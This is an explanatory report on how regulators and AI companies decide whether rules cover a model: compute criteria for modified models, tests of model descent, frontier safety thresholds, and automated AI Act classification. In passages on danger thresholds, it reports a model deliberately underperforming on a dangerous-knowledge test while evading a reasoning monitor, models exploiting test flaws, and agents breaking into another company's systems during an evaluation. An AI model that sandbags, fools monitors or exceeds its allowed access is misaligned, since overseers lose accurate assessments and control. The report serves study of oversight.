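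A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use compute as an indication of this, and count the modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its documentation duties then cover only the modification. But if the original has systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks itself.

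A third of the original training compute is a lot for a modification. A model with 300 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a modifier who retrained all its parameters would need about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach the criterion. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes 0.006% of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

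A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For an original with systemic risk, that is a third of the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of the Commission's 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². This substitute can be much stricter than a third of the original's actual compute. For an original trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, a third of the actual compute is about 90 times the substitute, so the modifier has a good reason to find out the real figure.

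The criterion also has gaps. If another company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to the same original model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the Act's threshold. The presumption would apply if the original provider had done this training. But the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the second company does not meet the criterion. The Commission could still find the change significant, because the criterion is only indicative.

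Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications add up. A company that spent 20% of the original compute in spring and another 20% in autumn would exceed the one-third threshold only if they do. Merging is even harder to measure this way, because averaging the weights of two models takes almost no compute. A company that merges in a second model as large as the first could calculate its modification as nearly 0% or as 100% of the original compute, depending on whether it counts the second model's training.

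### Comparing behaviour instead of compute

The one-third figure is based on the Commission's expectation that this much training will change a model significantly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change directly. Their study is in the same collection as the proposal for a benchmark score for high-impact capabilities, and the Joint Research Centre reports that the experts' work informed the guidelines.

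Their preferred method uses ability profiles like those from ADeLe. Testers measure the levels of both models in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|,

where C is a level of the original and C′ the same level after modification. If the levels go from 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.5 to 4.6, 4.2, 3.5 and 4.5, the distance is 0.9.

The researchers prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it adds up across successive changes in the same direction. But the sum treats gains and losses alike. It also ranks four gains of 0.2 above a single gain of 0.7, although the single large gain is probably more worrying for a rule about a dangerous ability.

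Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest no threshold for the distance, calling it mostly a policy choice that may need data on how many modified models each threshold would count as new. Measurement error also limits how low the threshold can be. Suppose each level has a 90% interval of about 0.25 on either side, like the level that decided the case of the invented Model K. Two independent tests of an unchanged model would then be about 0.7 apart on average, so a distance of 0.9 would be weak evidence of any change. Giving both models the same questions should reduce this error.

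Their other method compares the answers question by question, because two models with the same profile can still answer individual questions differently. It uses a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the value expected from two independent models. Suppose both models answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 3%, for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.75. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

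Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth and profiles depend less on the choice of benchmarks. They acknowledge that a profile is unsuitable for detecting a modification that improves performance on only a few tasks. Fine-tuning on pathogen engineering could be such a modification. CAPA on a set of biology questions might detect the change, and the number of correct answers would show whether the model had improved.

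The study does not establish when a modified model gains or loses systemic risk, or how well compute, cost or the amount of data predicts a change in behaviour. Removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same compute can have very different effects. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, can change behaviour without further training. The researchers propose experiments that would apply one kind of modification to several models at different strengths and check whether the strength predicts the distance between profiles. Until someone runs these experiments, it will be unknown how often the one-third criterion gives the wrong answer.

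### Testing descent from the weights

The compute criterion and the behavioural comparison both require the evaluator to know which model was the original. A company that fine-tuned a covered model might claim to have trained its own from scratch. An evaluator can check this claim with a statistical test of descent, which produces a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would resemble each other at least as strongly as these two do. A p-value of 0.01 means that unrelated models would show such a strong resemblance only one time in 100, which is not the same as a 1% chance that the two models are unrelated.

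Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models began from independent random weights. Each layer of a network contains hidden units, which a developer can reorder without changing the network's output. Fine-tuning normally leaves them in place, so the 17th unit of a fine-tuned model still resembles the 17th unit of its parent. In two unrelated models, the units have no reason to line up. The basic test has three steps:

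1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again. Do this 99 times.
3. Rank the real similarity among the 99 shuffled ones. If it is the highest of the 100, the p-value is 0.01.

If the models are unrelated, the real order is one more random order, equally likely to take any of the 100 places. A cut-off of 1% therefore has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, whatever data the developers used. This holds however the second developer trained its model, provided the first model's training method treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do.

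A faster version pairs each hidden unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models. It then combines the results from all layers, which can produce extremely small p-values without shuffling.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The faster version of their test gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs, so its recall (sensitivity) was 100%. With a cut-off of one in a million, the expected number of false matches among the other 141 pairs would be close to zero, so precision, the share of matches that are right, would be close to 100%. The test also matched Llemma to its ancestor, Llama 2, even though Llemma's extra training came to 37.5% of Llama 2's training budget. That is more than a third of the original training, the point at which the Commission would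 expect a new provider.

The test needs the weights of both models, and the models must have the same architecture. A developer could also defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no computation and leaves the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test. It matches the two models' hidden units twice, using a different signal from each layer each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. A shuffle should rearrange both signals in the same way. This test works across architectures and still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It doesn't guarantee an exact false-alarm rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were roughly uniform, as p-values should be for unrelated models.

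### Testing descent from the outputs

Many companies offer access to a model without releasing its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the outputs. To test one suspected parent, they proceed as follows:

1. Choose control models that resemble the suspected parent but are not ancestors of the suspect.
2. Give all the models the same random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation, and record the first token that each produces.
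3. Calculate how often the suspect's token matches the parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
4. For each control, calculate a p-value for the difference between the two match rates.
5. Report descent only if the parent's match rate is significantly higher than every control's, after a correction for the number of controls.

Suppose the suspect matches the parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 38%. The p-value for that difference is about 0.0007. With ten controls and an overall false-positive limit of 5%, the strictest cut-off after correction is 0.005. The p-value is below that, so the suspect tests positive for descent from the parent.

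The researchers tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In the main experiments the tester had to find the parent among many candidates. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Results with fewer prompts show how the two trade off:

| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
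|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

The larger models have 1 to 4 billion parameters and the smaller ones under a billion. Testing with more prompts identifies more descendants but slightly lowers precision, because the test starts to pick up weak similarities unrelated to descent. For example, two medical models trained on similar data may agree unusually often even though neither derives from the other. The 5% limit applies only to the claim that the match rate is higher than the controls' rates, not to the conclusion that one model descends from the other.

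The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller, more varied ones. A regulator testing a programming model would need other programming models as controls. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the developer isn't trying to evade the test. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises their practice of picking the single most similar candidate because it lacks rigorous guarantees, and proposes a method with provable ones.

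In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) identify related models using multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that few unrelated models give. In one illustration, a fine-tuned descendant repeated 39 of 40 such answers, while an unrelated model repeated only 10. Across 770 pairs from 56 public models, the method found 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate, again assuming no evasion. This evidence is unusually easy for a reviewer to read because it resembles a teacher's list of identical mistakes in two students' homework. However, building the test requires the original's internal scores for each answer, which a regulator would have to get from its provider.

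### One suspect and 200 covered models

A regulator may have to compare a suspect with every covered model, so false matches can add up even if the false-alarm rate is only 1% per comparison. With 200 covered models, a suspect unrelated to any of them will produce about 200 × 0.01 = 2 false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Screening 500 unrelated models would produce about 1,000 false matches.

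The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons, a cut-off of 0.01/200, or 0.00005, keeps the chance of any false match for an unrelated suspect to at most 1%. Nikolić and colleagues use a refinement called Holm–Bonferroni, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with the overall cut-off divided by the number of comparisons, the second with the cut-off divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off. This gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences.

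The correction is difficult to apply to some tests. With 99 shuffles, the basic weight test cannot give a p-value below 0.01, and it would need at least 19,999 shuffles to reach the corrected cut-off. The faster version reaches it easily. Stemma's false-alarm rate comes from counting errors on known pairs, so measuring a rate of 1 in 20,000 would take tens of thousands of unrelated pairs. A regulator could use a test like Stemma to draw up a shortlist and then demand the weights of the few models on it.

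### Distilled models

A distilled student model may share none of its teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a student as independent if its training started from its own random weights, so their tests will not flag it.

Several papers look for distillation in other ways. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives the suspect model and some reference models the same queries, then checks whether the teacher model assigns higher scores to the suspect's answers than to the others. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to identify the teacher, using the student's own base model as the reference. Its controlled experiments include only the 19 students that distillation had improved, so they provide little evidence about failed attempts at distillation.

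A teacher's developer can also plant a fingerprint, a distinctive pattern in the model's answers, before anyone copies the model. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a planted fingerprint remained detectable in a distilled student even when only 5% of the training examples came from the subject area that carried it. Five other fingerprinting methods failed in every distillation test. A regulator could not rely on fingerprints when the teacher was released without one.

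Proof of distillation would matter most under a rule that explicitly covers distilled models, as New York's original bill did. It would matter less in the EU, where the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count. It could still show that a provider had left the compute used to generate private training data out of its estimate.

### From descent to coverage

Whether one model derives from another is a question of fact. Researchers can fine-tune models themselves to create pairs with a known history, then measure a test's error rates on those pairs. Error rates are much harder to measure for a test of "significant change in capabilities", because people can disagree about the right answer even when they have all the data.

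But descent does not show what the modified model can do. A company could take a covered model and train away its knowledge of pathogens, add to that knowledge, or teach it to write advertisements, and the weight test could return a p-value near zero in all three cases. An unrelated model could be just as dangerous without the test linking it to the covered model. The evaluator would still need to test the modified model for the ability the rule concerns, using the original's results as a starting point. Its readable summary should report ancestry and ability separately, because a reviewer who sees a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ could easily mistake near-certainty about a model's ancestry for near-certainty that the rule covers it.

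## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a danger threshold

Before each release, the companies that build the largest models have to find out what a model can do, which a test of its ancestry does not show. Several of them have written rules that require extra safeguards for models with certain dangerous abilities, and each company decides whether its own rules cover a model. In 2026, such decisions delayed training runs and limited who could use a finished model.

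### OpenAI's two-stage test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of creating a threat using laboratory equipment, without human help.

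OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model before release. The tests measure proxies for dangerous capabilities, and each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed the real threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a second stage, called a "deep dive", which might include a laboratory study or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

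OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now improves its models too often to run a long expert study each time. OpenAI therefore relies on automated tests and uses the expert studies to check that those tests measure the right things. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar process, in which early-warning tests feed into a broader assessment.

OpenAI wants the automated tests to have both high precision and high recall, but it sets no numerical target for either. It treats any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework don't depend on training compute, so a model could be covered by a law that does and still fall below every threshold, or cross a threshold without being covered by such a law. OpenAI addresses compute-based laws in a separate document,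 the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### Four biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgement the first stage can require. OpenAI used four automated tests to decide whether Astra was High in biology. The table gives the results of three of them. Astra also scored above the threshold on the fourth, which asks models to fix errors in laboratory protocols written by experts.

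| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge of weapons work | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The thresholds come from experts' scores. The 31% threshold, for example, is roughly the score that the best fifth of 36 virologists reached. A model that scores higher can answer questions about what goes wrong in a virology experiment better than most specialists, but it may not be able to guide a novice through one.

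As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High. No simple rule would have reliably produced that result. Requiring a model to exceed all four thresholds would have cleared Astra, which fell short on published protocols. Requiring only one would have flagged Astra, but would probably flag most strong models. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to be useful and is considering retiring them.

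The tacit-knowledge result depends on how the testers count refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, or 63.3%. OpenAI also counts refusals and partial answers as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. This raises the score to 90%, or 54 questions, so Astra must have refused or only partly answered 16. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%. If it had done equally well on the 16, its overall score would also have been about 86%, still above the threshold. The cautious rule therefore probably gave the right verdict, though the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

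In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's figure for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule, which determines, for example, how to count a run in which the model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. If a law covered models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, Sol would be covered under the two higher figures but not under the lowest.

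The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. A law based on time horizons would therefore have to specify the scoring method as precisely as the number of hours.

### Why a low score tells a regulator more than a high one

Making a biological weapon takes many steps. If a model can't do an essential step, it can't do the whole job, so a single well-chosen test can rule the danger out. A high score on the same test shows only that the model can do that step.

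OpenAI used this reasoning to decide that Astra was not Critical in biology. It considers designing new pathogens one of several bottlenecks. It ran four automated tests of biological design, such as predicting how well altered viral shells would package their contents. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that the High safeguards were enough.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones score above a test's threshold. A model that scores below the threshold then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. For a model that scores above it, the chance rises from 10% to 17%. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should clear a model only when its chance of being dangerous is below about 2%. The company can therefore clear the low-scoring model on the test alone,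 but a reviewer has to assess the high-scoring one.

As models improve, more harmless ones also score above the threshold. Once 95% of them do, a model's chance of being dangerous is 10% whatever its score, so the test gives no information. The developer can then write a harder test, pay for a study of the real outcome, or assume that the model is dangerous.

In February 2026, OpenAI assumed that its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity capability, the first time it had treated a model that way. The model had reached the indicator levels on the company's automated cyber tests, so the tests could no longer rule out High capability. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High and that the classification was a precaution.

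A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities shows that a model lacks them only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. Astra underperformed in this experiment because it was told to, so the result is not evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But the result weakens the case for deciding that a model like Astra is below a danger threshold on the basis of low automated scores alone.

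### Anthropic's two biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic also has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards combine automated tests with evidence from people. Outside experts probe the model in long conversations, and in some trials participants plan dangerous work with and without its help. Automated question sets are most useful for the first threshold, which concerns known weapons, because the methods are known and an examiner can write down the right answers. This isn't possible for weapons that nobody has made, so the finding on the second threshold depends much more on whether experts think the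 model's ideas are new and workable, and on Anthropic's overall judgement.

That judgement can depend on fine distinctions. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but placed it below CB-2. These conclusions are consistent because a model can speed up a capable team's work without enabling a new class of weapon. However, an automated evaluator would need a measurable definition of that difference, and neither threshold provides one.

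### Do high biology scores mean that novices get real help?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet, on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Models of that generation already did better than most experts on written virology questions, so someone who relied on those scores would have expected a much larger benefit.

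The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the two nearly equal. A rough 95% interval for the language models' effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. The law that O'Keefe and Frazier imagine would cover a model that raises a novice's chance of success by 50%. Here, that would be a rise of 3.3 points, from 6.6% to 9.9%, which is well within the interval, so the trial can't show whether these models would have met that definition. It would have needed about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise.

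The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, which hints at a smaller benefit, though the differences could be due to chance. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones had replaced them by the time the results came out. No comparable published trial is known to have used models from 2026.

Written tests are quick but may greatly overstate the danger, while a trial large enough to settle the question would probably finish after the model was obsolete. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion that Astra should be treated as High. Until then, a precautionary classification is reasonable, because failing to flag a dangerous model would be much worse than flagging a safe one.

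### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

A company can test the dangerous outcome much more directly in cybersecurity than in biology. Nobody can ethically check whether a model helps people release a pathogen, but testers can ask the model to break into a computer they own, and a working attack demonstrates that it has the ability.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and exploit them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and the views of experts, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced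 that Astra had reached it.

Some of the evidence gathered by September came from automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This was weak evidence because Astra might have seen the flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws.

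The rest came from assessments led by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system. These results match the definition much more closely than any benchmark score does, and they probably explain why OpenAI could move from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days.

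Even so, OpenAI attributes its conclusion to the investigation as a whole, not to the attacks alone. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion, because publishing the attacks before the software's makers had fixed the flaws would help criminals, though an independent expert could inspect the attacks in confidence.

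The classification brought extra safeguards and delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for work on Astra and monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company attributed these measures partly to a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. A false alarm at this level would therefore delay a company's training and use up its computing, and the same company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

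The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause once a model reached the threshold. In practice, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It announced that Astra was Critical on the same day it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The announcements are compatible, but their timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the finding changed the release plan or OpenAI delayed the finding until the plan was ready.

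OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, after saying it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra.

### Should the thresholds be numbers?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition, and companies kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development. The grades are partly subjective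 and measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

The vagueness matters more now that laws refer to these documents. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a company's threshold was "meaningful" assistance, it would be hard to prove that the company had wrongly cleared a model.

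Thresholds can be more precise. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could try to check this. But the warning would come late, because OpenAI could confirm the acceleration only after it had lasted for months. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier but less precise indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

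The companies defend using judgement by arguing that any fixed score soon becomes misleading. Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench would have triggered almost any numerical rule, though leaked answers might have explained it. On the tacit-knowledge test, a rule that ignored refusals would have rewarded OpenAI for training the model to refuse. Benchmarks also contain faulty questions, and better tools can raise a model's score after the test. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is this uncertain, but point out that it limits what outsiders can assess in advance.

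A company's judgement about its own model is harder to defend than an independent one. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They want auditors to choose their own tests instead of validating the company's. But they also think the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

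There is some doubt about how firmly OpenAI's internal checks apply. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. The 2025 framework has the Safety Advisory Group review a report on every covered model, but *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The process it describes is stricter in other respects, with a safety review at each stage and new "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

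Companies could make their errors measurable without giving up their discretion. Before each decision, they could record the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and the result that would change their minds. For example, if OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex a 30% chance of being High, later studies of that model and others could show whether about three in ten of the models given a 30% chance were in fact High. "Treated as High" can't be checked this way because it could mean a probability of 5% or 95%. Once a model has the High safeguards, the company also has little reason to pay for a study of whether the model needed them.

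## Language models that read documentation and apply the legal text

When a rule depends on what a system is for, tests of dangerous abilities can't settle whether it applies. The EU's AI Act defines most "high-risk" AI systems by their intended use. Its list includes filtering job applications, evaluating students, setting priorities for emergency services and scoring people's creditworthiness. If a bank uses one network for both credit scoring and fraud detection, only the first use is high-risk under the credit scoring entry, because that entry excludes fraud detection.

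The Act can exempt a listed use from high-risk classification if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which was open for comment until 23 July 2026, gives practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk.

### Questionnaires and language models

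The simplest way to automate such a decision is a fixed questionnaire. In the AI Act Compliance Checker, an online tool, a company picks answers about its role and its system from set lists, and the software uses fixed rules to list the duties that probably apply. The same answers always lead to the same result, and a reviewer can retrace every step.

The drawback is that the person filling in the form does the difficult legal work. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) built a similar tool at Delft University of Technology for a draft of the Act, which they describe in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. It has 20 questions, and a user answers at most 12 of them. The first is whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", which is much of what the user wants to find out.

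A language model can read a system's technical documentation alongside the legal text and give a reasoned conclusion about whether the law applies. It might find that a "scheduling assistant" also ranks job applicants, even if the company left this out of a form. But its reasoning is harder to retrace than a series of answers to fixed questions, and it can misread the law as well as the facts.

Both kinds of tool depend on information from the developer. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) sets out design goals for an automated "Inspector" of AI systems. The information it uses should be complete, up to date and verifiable if it comes from an untrusted source, and should include the system's intended use, because that determines which rules apply. The Inspector should also report which provision a system breaks and where, so that whoever repairs the system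 knows what to fix. Someone reviewing whether a system is covered similarly needs to know which clause applies and which passage in the documentation brings the system under it.

### How well do people sort AI systems into risk classes?

A comparison between a language model and experts should account for how well the experts can classify systems themselves. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports the German organisation's classification of more than 100 AI systems used in companies, based on drafts of the law. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. At these rates, an evaluator that sent every high-risk or unclear system to an official would clear only 420 of 1,000 systems.

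In the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), lawyers and computer scientists had similar trouble with the original 2021 draft. They estimated the Act would regulate about 30% of the German systems they examined, but often could not tell whether a provision applied.

To measure the disagreement directly, the Delft team recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, and gave them short descriptions of eight AI systems. Four were obvious cases from the draft Act, and four were cases that earlier writers had found difficult. Each participant sorted four of the eight systems into risk classes using only the legal text, and the other four using the decision tree.

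On the obvious cases, accuracy rose from 65.6% (21 of 32 answers) without the tree to 71.9% (23 of 32) with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the participants with a legal background, working from the text alone, got only 10 of 14 right.

Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, values above 0.8 are satisfactory, and values from 0.67 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

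| Participants | Obvious cases, text only | Obvious cases, with tree | Difficult cases, text only | Difficult cases, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Other backgrounds | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

All of these values are below 0.67. The tree seems to have helped people without legal training on the obvious cases, but agreement on the difficult ones fell in both groups. One difficult case was a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to make the driver keep going. Some participants considered it a prohibited manipulation of behaviour, while others thought it benefited drivers and employers and called it high-risk.

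Participants also wanted to know more about each system's purpose, data and output. In *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, the thesis behind the study, Hanif (2023) likewise attributes the trouble with hard cases to missing context and unclear legal terms. An evaluator that reads full documentation could fill in much of the context, but that context would not settle how much harm counts as "significant".

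### AIReg-Bench

The most detailed test of language models on this kind of work comes from Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*. They wanted to know whether a model that reads a system's documentation reaches the same conclusions as lawyers about compliance with the AI Act. Companies publish almost no such documentation, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write it in three stages:

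1. It invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including traffic safety, exam monitoring, hiring and credit scoring.
2. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it devised subtle ways in which the system might break the article. The articles cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation for each case, with a third of the excerpts steered towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

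This produced 120 excerpts. Two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student annotated them, and all six listed regulation as a specialism. Each excerpt went to three of them, who rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and gave written reasons. They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

One excerpt describes a traffic system trained mostly on data from wealthy city centres. The outlying districts had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated hazards there. The developer had tried to correct this and added a warning for users. The annotators scored compliance with the article on training data as 2, 3 and 3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3, on the grounds that the developer had documented the bias thoroughly but had not fixed it.

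Agreement among the annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one. Without those two, alpha would have been about 0.79, but the researchers kept everyone's scores to avoid choosing their data after seeing the results.

They then gave ten language models the same excerpts and articles, with nearly the same instructions, and compared each model's score with the annotators' median. Their main measure is a weighted version of Cohen's kappa,

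κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance).

Squaring makes a two-point error count four times as much as a one-point error. As with alpha, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The table also gives the average error in points and how often a model's score was more lenient or more strict than the median.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average error | More lenient | Stricter |
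|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.46 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.56 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
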